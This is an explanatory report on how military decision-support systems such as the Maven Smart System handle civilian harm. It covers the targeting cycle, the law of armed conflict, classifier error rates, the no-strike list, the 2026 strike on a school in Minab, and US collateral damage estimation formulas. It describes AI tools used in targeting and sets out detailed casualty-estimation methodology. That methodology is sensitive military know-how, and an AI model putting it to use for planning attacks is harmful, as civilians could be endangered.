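# How military decision-support systems handle harm to civilians

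## Decision support in targeting and the law on harm to civilians

A military decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data and offers assessments or recommendations to a human decision-maker. Armed forces have long used such software to move supplies and plan artillery fire, and since the late 2010s they have increasingly used it for targeting. Programs trained on large sets of examples search drone video for vehicles, merge reports from many sensors onto one map, and propose ways to attack what they find. The law of armed conflict places its duties towards civilians on the people who plan and order attacks. Those people now depend on software for much of what they know about a target and the people who live next to it.

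Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself once someone has switched it on. According to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), the United Nations describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without any intervention by its operator, resulting in loss of life. A decision-support system may find the target, rank it and suggest the bomb, but a person has to order the strike.

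In November 2026, talks in Geneva on a binding treaty about autonomous weapons broke down over Russian objections, and the states present settled for further work on a text that may not be legally binding. Even the treaty that more than 100 states wanted would probably not have covered decision-support software if it had followed the UN description of autonomous weapons, because a human intervenes when such software is used.

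The distinction is less clear in an operations room. The newsletter Banner and Backbone relays reporting by *The Intercept* on a 2019 strike at Barisha, in Syria. An algorithm flagged a vehicle that the people watching had overlooked, and the commander on the ground ordered a strike. A person made that decision, and nobody would call the algorithm a weapon, but the commander might never have faced the decision if the algorithm had not flagged the vehicle.

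### One strike through the targeting cycle

US joint doctrine, which the American services share, divides targeting into six phases, and NATO's version is similar. Staff move back and forth between the phases as information comes in. The strike described below and all its numbers are invented.

Rockets have been landing on an airfield for a week. In phase one, which sets the end state and the commander's objectives, the commander orders the staff to stop the rocket fire within three days. Software does little in this phase beyond summarising reports. The commander's guidance shapes every later phase because it defines success, and the commander can include limits on civilian harm in it from the start.

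Analysts use software heavily in phase two, target development and prioritisation. Detection algorithms scan drone footage and mark trucks that resemble rocket carriers. Another program links the trucks' movements over several nights to one address, a garage under a three-storey apartment building. Analysts combine this with intercepted calls and an informant's report, and conclude that an armed group assembles its rockets there. They check the address against the no-strike list, a database of places protected from attack, such as schools and hospitals. The apartment building is not on the list, but a clinic two doors away is.

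In phase three, capabilities analysis, planners compare ways to attack the target. A large bomb would certainly destroy the garage, a small missile probably would, and a raid by soldiers might, at more risk to them. Planning software predicts what each weapon would do to the structure. Collateral damage estimation, the standard procedure for predicting a strike's incidental harm before approval, gives an expected number of civilian deaths. Suppose the estimate is eleven deaths for the large bomb at night, when the residents are at home, and three for the small missile in mid-morning, when most of them are out.

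In phase four, the commander decides and assigns forces. The week of evidence reaches the commander as a summary, in a folder or on a screen, with a location, a few images, the options and their estimates, and a lawyer's advice. Programs can match aircraft to the target by distance, fuel and weapons on board, but the commander judges whether the expected harm is acceptable.

In phase five, the crew plans and carries out the mission. A drone films the building, and software tracks anything that moves. Ten minutes before the weapon is due to be released, several children walk into the courtyard. Their presence can affect the strike only if someone is watching the feed and is able to stop it.

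In phase six, assessment, analysts use software that detects changes to compare images from before and after the strike, and they check whether the rockets have stopped. They can also try to find out who died. If the staff estimated three civilian deaths and the strike killed eight civilians, they need to know that before they trust the next estimate. Armed forces have traditionally put far more effort into measuring what a strike did to the enemy than what it did to civilians, so the people making estimates in phase three often never learn of such errors.

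### The Maven Smart System

The main current example of such software is the US military's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to label objects in drone footage because analysts could not keep up with the volume. Google was the original AI contractor. More than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and the company let the contract lapse. Palantir, a data-analysis firm with roots in intelligence work, replaced Google and built the present system.

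A Marine Corps message describes the Maven Smart System as government-owned, contractor-operated commercial software that holds the Defense Department's own data (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The system takes in drone video with objects already detected, satellite imagery, troop records, and logistics and supply status. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) adds intelligence reports and maps to this list and gives officials' figure of about six million pages of text a day.

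The software automatically picks out possible targets from all this. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story, lists enemy vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles among the things the software identifies. The list does not include civilians. This is weak evidence about what the software can display, since much of it runs on classified networks, but it shows what officials and reporters think of first when they describe the system.

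A commander sees "essentially an overlay", a picture of the theatre of war with the different feeds laid over one another, according to Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In a demonstration described in another Newsmax article, a Pentagon official showed how an observed threat becomes a targeting workflow. The software compares the available aircraft and weapons and presents options. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), named after the head of the Pentagon's AI office, describes a single interface in which users identify targets, weigh responses and track outcomes. Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. One screen now covers phases two to six of the cycle.

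Users can also question the system in ordinary language through a language model. In the spring of 2026 that model was Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic was then in dispute with the Pentagon over the company's refusal to allow fully automated strikes. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets, which would make it decision support.

By late 2026 Maven was in use across the US forces. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a history of the project, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that every US combatant command was using it. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, according to an official quoted by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, and Marine Corps units at every level have been able to get accounts since 1 October. Palantir's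 contract has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

Maven's administrative standing is less settled. In March the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record, which brings stable long-term funding, by the end of the fiscal year in September. He also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, to the Pentagon's AI office. On 13 November that office became the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Writing nearly eight weeks after Feinberg's deadline, Vincent mentioned his directive but no completed designation (*Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026). Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm to her who was running the Maven program.

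Officials credit Maven with the pace of the 2026 air campaign against Iran. Stanley said in September that it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The figure is better evidence of the campaign's tempo than of Maven's effect on it. Staffs work in parallel and may have prepared many of the targets long before the war, and Manson cautioned that the high count in the opening hours need not be due to AI. Still, Central Command, which ran the campaign, told her that AI had cut some processes from days or hours to as little as seconds; the legal duties that apply to each attack did not change.

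### Distinction, precautions and proportionality

Most of those duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states are party to it. Israel is not, nor is the United States, which signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Both accept that distinction, precautions and proportionality bind them in some form as customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow out of a sense of obligation, though the United States disputes parts of the Protocol's wording.

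Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, military objectives, and civilians directly participating in hostilities. Article 51 forbids making civilians the object of attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, which strike military targets and civilians without distinction. An object such as a building becomes a military objective when it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. The rocket workshop in the garage meets that test, but its presence does not change the civilian status of the families upstairs. Lawyers disagree about whether the workshop makes the whole building a military objective or only the garage. If the whole building is a military objective, damage to the apartments is excluded from the count of civilian harm, but the deaths of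 residents are still included.

Article 57 sets out the required precautions, beginning with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm. They must give effective warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Where several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose attack would endanger civilians least. Many states interpret "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military needs.

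The proportionality rule appears in both articles. It bans an attack that "may be expected" to cause incidental harm that is excessive relative to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Incidental harm covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, alone or together, so counting deaths is not enough to assess it. A vague hope of breaking the enemy's morale does not qualify as a concrete and direct advantage. The rule compares the harm and advantage expected before the attack, so a strike that kills many people whom nobody could have foreseen may be lawful, while a strike may be unlawful even if it kills nobody, provided the attacker expected excessive harm.

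The Protocol gives no formula for weighing civilian deaths against destroyed rockets, and sets no threshold above which harm becomes excessive. Both would be hard to define, because civilian deaths and military gains have no common unit and reasonable people value them differently. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the war-crimes tribunal in The Hague observed that a human-rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would be unlikely to assign the same values. It added that commanders from different military traditions would not always agree in close cases. The committee chose the standard of the "reasonable military commander", on the view that in many cases such commanders would agree that the harm was plainly out of proportion.

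Commanders have some discretion in applying this standard. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its commentary on the Protocol, allows them a "fairly broad margin of judgement" and appeals to common sense and good faith. But a commander's honest belief is not enough if no reasonable commander could have shared it. The same tribunal, in its 2003 judgment of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, making reasonable use of the available information.

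That last condition matters for decision support because software increases the information available to a commander. A commander who has a live picture of the courtyard and does not look at it seems to be in a weaker legal position than one who never had the picture. A commander who relies on a casualty estimate presumably needs some reason to trust it. Neither point is settled case law, but both follow fairly naturally from the test.

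Precautions come first because proportionality applies to the harm that remains once the feasible precautions are in place. In the garage example, if a reasonable commander could regard eleven civilian deaths as not excessive, given what the rockets are doing to the airfield, the night attack with the large bomb would pass the proportionality test. It would still be unlawful if the morning attack with the small missile was feasible and would stop the rockets equally well, because the commander would have failed to minimise the harm. The proportionality test should therefore be applied to the three deaths expected from the morning attack, which is why some lawyers call it a final safeguard. The order is not rigid, since the duty to take precautions lasts until the weapon lands and new facts can reopen both questions. But reversing it is dangerous, because a staff that first asks whether eleven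 deaths are acceptable may never ask whether there could have been three. A screen that shows one option with one estimate makes it easy to miss that second question.

### The civilian-harm dilemma

The rules settle many cases. An attacker may not strike a school that has no military use, however much the attacker might gain. Striking an ammunition dump in an empty desert raises no question of civilian harm. If a different hour or weapon would remove the danger to civilians without any military disadvantage, the attacker must make that change.

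In the civilian-harm dilemma, an attacker can strike a lawful target only by endangering civilians, and both the harm and the gain are uncertain. The garage still poses this dilemma after every precaution. The estimate of three deaths rests on assumptions about who goes out in the morning, and the true number might be none or nine. The gain is just as uncertain. The group may have moved its rockets the night before, or it may have a second workshop across town, in which case the strike would stop attacks on the airfield for only a few days. Waiting for better information could resolve some of this uncertainty, but the rockets would keep landing in the meantime, and they may kill people too.

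Any decision-support system builds in some treatment of such a case, even if its designers never meant it to. The first question is how the data represent harm, since the families upstairs may appear as a number, as a category of building, or not at all. The second is how to weigh that harm against the expected gain, whether by a rule, a formula or someone's judgement. The third is who or what should do the weighing, and whether it matters that a commander can imagine the people in the building while the software, so far as anyone knows, cannot. Representation comes first because nobody can weigh harm to people whom the data leave out.

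## How people and buildings are recorded as civilian or military

The casualty estimates in the invented garage strike depend on a record that people live above the garage. If the database listed the address only as a vehicle workshop, and no other occupied building lay within range, the software would estimate zero casualties for both the large bomb and the small missile. The large bomb would then look like the better choice because it is more certain to destroy the workshop. A program that adds up recorded residents cannot distinguish an empty building from one that nobody has surveyed unless its designers have given it a way to mark the difference.

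A classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, can use sensor or phone data to label a person or vehicle as civilian or military within seconds. Analysts label most buildings by entering them in a database with a code for their use. Testers can measure a classifier's error rate, at least in principle. But a database entry may be correct when an analyst makes it and wrong ten years later, and testing the software won't reveal the error.

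### From a score to a label

Developers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled. For drone video, the examples are frames in which someone has drawn boxes around trucks, tanks and launchers and named each one. During training, the program adjusts its internal settings until its answers mostly match the labels. Given a new frame, it draws a box around each object it detects and assigns a category and a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how well the object fits that category. It can choose only among the categories in its training data. If those include trucks but not buses, a school bus will either get no box or get the label "truck".

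Programs analyse phone data in much the same way, using call and location records instead of pixels. Analysts start with phones that they believe belong to fighters and record measurements of each one, such as how often its owner changes the SIM card, which other phones it contacts and where it is at night. The program finds patterns that distinguish these phones from the rest, then scores every other phone by how closely it resembles them. Israel's Lavender system, described in a later section, reportedly scored residents of Gaza in a broadly similar way. A civilian could resemble a fighter on all of these measurements, for example a nurse who treats fighters or a man who rings his brother in the armed group every evening.

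A score becomes a label when someone sets a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the system flags everyone who scores 0.8 or more as a suspected fighter. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 flags more fighters but also more civilians. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore deciding how many civilians to put at risk for each extra fighter caught, even if the threshold looks like an ordinary software setting. The label also doesn't show how high the score was, so people who score 0.81 and 0.99 get the same flag.

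A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the person is a fighter only if about nine in ten of the people who receive that score really are fighters. Testers have to check this on data from the place where the system will be used. According to Military Times, a news outlet for the US forces, an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021, even though it reported 90% confidence in its answers. Daniel Simpson, the general who disclosed this, blamed the training data.

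### The share of flagged people who are fighters

Three numbers determine how far to trust a flag. Let *p* be the share of fighters among everyone screened, *s* the share of fighters whom the system flags, and *f* the share of civilians whom it flags by mistake. Then:

share of flagged people who are fighters = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The top line gives the correct flags, and the bottom line gives all the flags, correct and mistaken.

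In a hypothetical case, an army screens 1,000,000 adults, 3% of whom are fighters, using a classifier that catches 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 3% of the civilians. It would flag 27,000 fighters and 29,100 civilians, so more than half of the people flagged would be civilians.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Civilians | 29,100 | 940,900 | 970,000 |
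| Total | 56,100 | 943,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 56,100 people flagged, 27,000 (48%) are fighters and the other 29,100 are civilians. The population has about 32 civilians for every fighter, so a small error rate among civilians produces more flags than a high success rate among fighters.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this problem. The classifier is right about 96.8% of the people it screens, but a program that labelled everyone a civilian would be right about 97%. The share of flagged people who are fighters also depends heavily on *p*, which the classifier's designers do not control. If the army used the same classifier in a district where only 0.5% of adults were fighters, just 13% of the flagged people would be fighters. Raising the threshold reduces the number of civilians wrongly flagged, but the system then misses more fighters. Suppose a stricter setting caught 70% of the fighters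 and wrongly flagged 1% of the civilians. In the original population, 68% of the flagged people would then be fighters, but the system would miss 9,000 fighters instead of 3,000.

These rates are doubtful in a real war because nobody has a reliable list of fighters. Testers have to compare the classifier's flags with analysts' labels. If the analysts counted clerks in an armed group's civil administration as fighters, the classifier will flag other clerks, and testers will record those flags as correct.

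Article 50 of Additional Protocol I treats a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article specifies how much doubt is needed. Britain declared on ratification that the rule on persons applies only where substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. The United States long disputed that customary law contained such a presumption, but in July 2023 the Pentagon revised its law-of-war manual to tell commanders to presume protected status unless the available information indicates a military objective.

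A flag that is wrong more often than right leaves substantial doubt on any ordinary reading. It is still a good reason to look more closely, because it raises the chance that a given person is a fighter from 3% to 48%. Under the presumption, the person remains a civilian until other evidence removes the doubt. However, software displays the flag as a positive finding and does not display the presumption unless the designers create an entry for it. A system could show the 48% next to each flag, or keep "unconfirmed" as a separate label that counts as civilian in every later calculation.

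### Maven's recognition accuracy

Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeated in March 2026. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven correctly identified fewer than 30%. The Pentagon has greatly expanded its use of Maven since 2024, and these figures may not apply to the current software.

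These figures also cannot go into the formula above, which needs separate rates for missed targets and false alarms. A figure of 60% could mean that the software misses tanks, which mainly endangers soldiers, or that it mistakes tractors for tanks, which endangers farmers. A good test result would also not necessarily carry over to a battlefield. The engineer Zena Assaad and the lawyer Jessica Dorsey (*Designing Lawful Military AI*, 2025) argue that battlefields differ too much in terrain and population, and civilians come and go too unpredictably, for any data set to cover them completely. They add that operators turned Maven from video analysis to targeting by experimenting with it. A test of how well it labels trucks would be weak evidence of how well it helps to choose targets.

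US forces rely mainly on records to determine whether a building is civilian or military, because even perfect image recognition would not settle the status of most buildings. For example, a camera can correctly identify a two-storey building without showing whether officers or pupils use it.

### The no-strike list

The rules for these records are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction once restricted to official use. The instruction shows how the system is meant to work, though current practice may differ in places.

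Each facility has an entry in a national intelligence database, with a five-digit category code for its function. The code for a hospital is 43410, for a primary or secondary school 49610 and for an apartment complex 49720. The instruction sorts protected places into two categories by sensitivity. Category I, the most sensitive, contains nonmilitary schools, medical facilities, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps, and dams whose destruction could flood civilian areas. Category II contains homes, markets, stadiums and most public utilities. Staff can begin a no-strike list by searching the database for a core set of codes. Category I places usually form the main part of the list, which is how the invented clinic could be on it when the apartment building was not.

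The regional military command, which for Iran is Central Command, maintains the list, and its commander approves it. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main producer of intelligence on foreign militaries, maintains the underlying records on schools and religious and cultural sites. Its medical intelligence centre does the same for hospitals. Everyone involved in targeting must report protected places, with their location, function and preferably an outline of the grounds. The office responsible for that type of record then checks the code, and the command verifies the entry and sends the updated list to its units. If a place is at risk, the command can add it before the checks are complete.

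Staff must compare the no-strike list with the list of targets whenever either one changes. The comparison will catch a building that appears on both lists, but it will miss a school that the database records only as part of a military base, because the building has no school code to conflict with its listing as a target.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff foresaw part of this problem. Their instruction requires analysts to outline a protected place inside a military installation as a separate facility with its own code, and to assume that it serves its civilian function unless they have confirmed otherwise. This resembles the legal presumption of civilian use. Similarly, if analysts do not know whether human shields near a target are there voluntarily, they must count them in the casualty estimate. Both rules help only if someone has noticed the protected place or the people.

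The instruction also says that, before a strike, commands should ensure that the images used to estimate collateral damage are no more than 90 days old. The commander of the operation may extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change among the protected places in the area. According to a footnote, the limit does not require anyone to update the database, so an analyst can comply by using a week-old image with a ten-year-old record of what the building is. The instruction adds that identifying the target is not primarily the job of the analyst who estimates collateral damage. An analyst who checks a recent image for protected buildings around a target may therefore never check whether the target itself is protected.

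### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran. But within days US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, two officials told Reuters (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). ProPublica noted that Bellingcat, an open-source investigations group, had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the area beside the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

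The fullest public account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, and outsiders cannot yet check it against the inquiry's report.

The school building once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Sources differ slightly on when it separated. ProPublica says maps have marked it as a school since at least 2013, while Amnesty International's study of satellite images, cited by Military Times, dates the wall between school and base to some point between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images in Bloomberg's investigation show separate walls and entrances by 2017, and painted walls, a football pitch and play markings by 2018. According to Associated Press reporting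 in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*, the school had a website and appeared under its own name on online maps. Anyone checking the building's use could therefore have identified it as a school within minutes.

At least one US analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, the officials told Bloomberg, but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. In that database, the site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Central Command then used outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data to set the site's target coordinates, according to early findings reported by CNN and the *New York Times*. In March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had verified the data before the strike.

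ProPublica said a key question was whether the school was on the no-strike list. If the database recorded the school only under a military code, a search by school codes would have missed it, and comparing the list with the targets would have shown no conflict. This explanation is an inference from the 2015 instruction, and the Pentagon has not confirmed it, but it fits the reported facts better than the alternative, that the school was on the list and staff struck it anyway. If anyone had applied the 2015 rule on protected places inside bases, the school would have had its own outline and code years earlier.

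#### The number of dead

Published counts of the deaths range from about 150 to 180. In the first week, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 pupils had died, which Reuters could not confirm. Iranian health officials soon gave a total above 165, most of them children under 12, and Iranian and UN officials later put it at 168 or more. The local prosecutor has since issued a more detailed count of 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab*. A breakdown from the Spanish news agency EFE, published in ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), adds up to the same total: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

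Early doubts about the numbers were reasonable because the first figures all came from Iranian officials. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, the journalist Banafsheh Zand asked what 65 boys would have been doing in a girls' school. EFE's later breakdown explains their presence, as it describes a school with 403 boys and girls on two floors. Zand also said that the school served the children of Revolutionary Guard sailors and that Iran was using them as shields, but the pupils would still be civilians even if that were true.

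A detailed count from one party to the war is not independent confirmation, but the later figures agree closely. The remaining disagreement about the total does not change the explanation of how the strike happened.

#### What part AI played

The public evidence suggests that the error came from an outdated record more than from a classifier that mistook a school for a base. According to the Los Angeles Times, staff loaded the site into Maven with other candidate targets, still under its old classification, and it was among those recommended for the first day. The White House wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Staff had spent hours preparing target lists in earlier conflicts, but officials said Maven had reduced much of that work to several minutes. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site, partly because of staff cuts, which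 a later section covers.

The same officials said that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that other people were responsible for the data and for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people were to blame for the strike because they had fed old data into the system. Palantir has a commercial interest in this view, but it could still be correct.

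The accounts are more compatible than they appear, because people failed to correct the record and the software then quickly moved the faulty record to the top of a target list. Staff who thought Maven checked its inputs would have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was correct. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. If so, such a check was probably feasible before the war.

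Less is known about how the site came to be recommended for the first day. Military Times reports that Maven used its language model, Claude, to rank targets by strategic importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. It is not publicly known whether Maven used Claude for either task in the case of the school. On 12 March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target, and whether a person had verified it.

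#### The investigations

In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to attribute the strike to the United States and to regard it as a war crime. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the crime was launching indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. The mission said that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Amnesty had concluded in March that US forces failed to take all feasible precautions. The UN report is not legally binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it. The report's reasoning is hard to fault on the known facts, because anyone could easily have identified the school and Article 52 names schools among the objects that attackers must presume to be civilian.

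The Pentagon's inquiry began in March under a general from outside Central Command. In testimony to the House in May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, linked the damage to a US attack. In July CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg that by September the inquiry had been nearly complete for months.

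Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then told Pentagon staff they planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has similar language. On 27 November, after the elections, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not disclosed its findings. That week, a court in Tehran held its first hearing in a civil case in which relatives of the dead are seeking compensation from the United States.

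## How expected civilian casualties are estimated

Once staff have identified a target, they estimate how many civilians an attack on it would harm. US forces do this with collateral damage estimation, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in the same 2015 instruction as the no-strike list. The basic procedure appears to have changed little since then. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) refers to a newer edition of the instruction, dated 31 July 2024, and lists the same five levels of analysis, though details within them may differ. Training centres in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands follow the same course. CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), a French doctrine document, describes the French method as fully interoperable with the one US and NATO forces use.

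### The five questions

The procedure is built on five questions, which staff must answer before any attack:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or hazards such as stored chemicals within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
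5. Is the harm excessive relative to the expected military advantage, and do the rules of engagement require a higher commander to decide?

Analysts look for a less harmful weapon before they estimate casualties, which matches the legal order of precautions before proportionality. But they can stop as soon as an option meets the procedure's threshold for acceptable risk, even if another option would harm fewer people. An estimate marked "low" therefore does not show that the attacker has taken every feasible precaution.

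The last question has a legal part, whether the harm would be excessive, and an administrative part, who must approve the attack. The casualty estimate cannot settle the legal part, because a commander also has to consider the attack's military advantage, which the estimate does not include. An analyst can settle the administrative part by comparing the estimate with the casualty cut-off value, which the next section covers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff repeat only the administrative part in their appendix on casualty estimates.

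### The five levels

Analysts try to avoid having to count casualties. At each of the first four levels, they draw a hazard area around the target and look for civilian buildings or gathering places inside it. If they find none, they mark the estimate "low", and the commander may attack under the restrictions for that level. If they find any, they mark it "high" and move to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon usually shrink the hazard area.

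| Level | What the analyst considers | Main restriction if the estimate is low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any conventional weapon | None |
| 2 | Guided weapons in general | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | That warhead, or one with a smaller hazard area |
| 4 | The warhead's effect on the types of building nearby | Usually, the warhead must explode inside the target or underground |
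| 5 | The expected number of casualties | The weapon already chosen, sometimes only at certain hours |

The size of the hazard area depends on the reach of the explosion and on how far the weapon might miss. The allowance for a miss combines the radius around the aim point within which 90% of weapons land with the radius within which the target's true position lies 90% of the time. The total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, so hypothetical errors of 6 and 8 metres would give 10 metres. This allowance covers a bomb that lands beside the right building, but not an accurate strike on a building wrongly chosen as the target.

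A strike with a "low" estimate can still hurt people. For the first three levels, the Joint Chiefs set the edge of the hazard area where a person has a less than 10% chance of a serious wound. They assume that the person is standing in the open in a summer-weight uniform, so the standard for harm to civilians is based on a soldier. French doctrine leaves the threshold to the defence staff and gives 0.1%, 1% and 10% as examples. An estimate for the same weapon and the same number of people nearby could therefore be low under one policy and high under another.

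At level 4, the threshold is a less than 1% chance of structural damage to neighbouring buildings from blast. The Joint Chiefs assume here that civilians are indoors and that a warhead exploding underground or inside the target will throw few fragments at them. They acknowledge that nobody has characterised the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although forces in the field have found it a significant hazard. They also recommend artillery shells fuzed to burst in the air at this level, because they expect civilians to have taken cover. These shells do less damage to buildings but spread more fragments over anyone outside.

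Some targets require a level 5 estimate however small the weapon. They include dual-use buildings, which have both military and civilian uses, and targets with human shields who are there unwillingly or whose status is unknown. Analysts must also make a level 5 estimate if an attack would release toxic substances, or if a market, park or other outdoor gathering place lies within the level 3 hazard area. The hypothetical garage under an apartment building would probably count as dual-use, so even an attack with the small missile would require a casualty estimate.

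When a target may soon disappear, forward observers or aircrew can make a quicker estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded form of the procedure and warn that it can increase the risk.

### The casualty formula

At level 5, the analyst makes a separate calculation for each affected building or outdoor place:

casualty estimate = (affected square feet / 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

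The analyst calculates the affected area by multiplying together the building's length, width, number of floors and the share of the building inside the hazard area. Population density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. The casualty factor is the share of those people the analyst expects to become casualties, and is either 0.25 or 1.0.

A three-floor building that measures 50 by 30 feet has a total floor area of 4,500 square feet. If 35% of it lies inside the hazard area, 1,575 square feet are affected. At an invented nighttime population density of 5 people per 1,000 square feet, that space contains 7.875 people. A casualty factor of 1.0 gives 7.875 casualties, and a factor of 0.25 gives about 1.97. Analysts add up the results for all the affected places and round up the total, so this building alone would produce an estimate of 8 casualties with the first factor or 2 with the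 second.

The factor for a neighbouring building depends mainly on its distance from the aim point. The factor is 1.0 if any part of the building lies within the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 if the building reaches only into the outer half. For example, if the radius is 35 feet and the building stands end-on to the explosion, the estimate is 8 casualties when the nearest wall is 17 feet from the aim point and 2 when it is 18 feet away.

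The Joint Chiefs wanted a method that was simple and repeatable, with or without software, and a two-step factor serves that purpose. But it also lets a planner cut the estimate by three-quarters by moving the aim point one foot, which would hardly change the real danger. If the cut-off value were 5, that move would also change who had to approve the strike.

#### The population density table

The Joint Chiefs released the density table without its figures. It has rows for more than 20 kinds of place, including slums, schools, restaurants and stadiums, and columns for day, night and special events. Regional commands are responsible for the figures for their own areas, and they work with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, to set priorities for the tables. Without the figures, outsiders can check the arithmetic but not whether a typical estimate is realistic.

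The estimate rises in direct proportion to population density. If relatives fleeing another district moved into the example building and doubled its night population, the estimate at factor 1.0 would rise from 8 to 16. The Joint Chiefs base the table on standard maximum densities for normal activities, so its figures are probably high for ordinary conditions but could be too low when war crowds families into fewer homes.

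Analysts can replace the table's figure if they have watched a building long enough to know who uses it and when. Their estimate stays valid only while they keep the information current. For a dual-use target, they use any intelligence they have on the number of people inside, count everyone as a civilian unless the intelligence shows otherwise, and apply a factor of 1.0 to the part within the hazard area.

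Analysts estimate civilian casualties separately for day and night. If the night estimate exceeds the cut-off value and the day estimate does not, they mark the target "Day attack only". The formula can therefore support a precaution, such as the mid-morning strike on the garage, if the commander's deadline leaves time to wait.

### What the estimate leaves out

Most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, according to a footnote in the instruction. The formula does not correct for this error, because it counts civilians in the buildings around a military target but counts people inside the target only if analysts have recorded a civilian use or know of human shields there. If staff treated the school in Minab as a purely military site, the estimate would have included none of its pupils, whatever density the table gave for schools. A low estimate is therefore not evidence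 that staff have identified the target correctly, and a better formula would not prevent misidentification.

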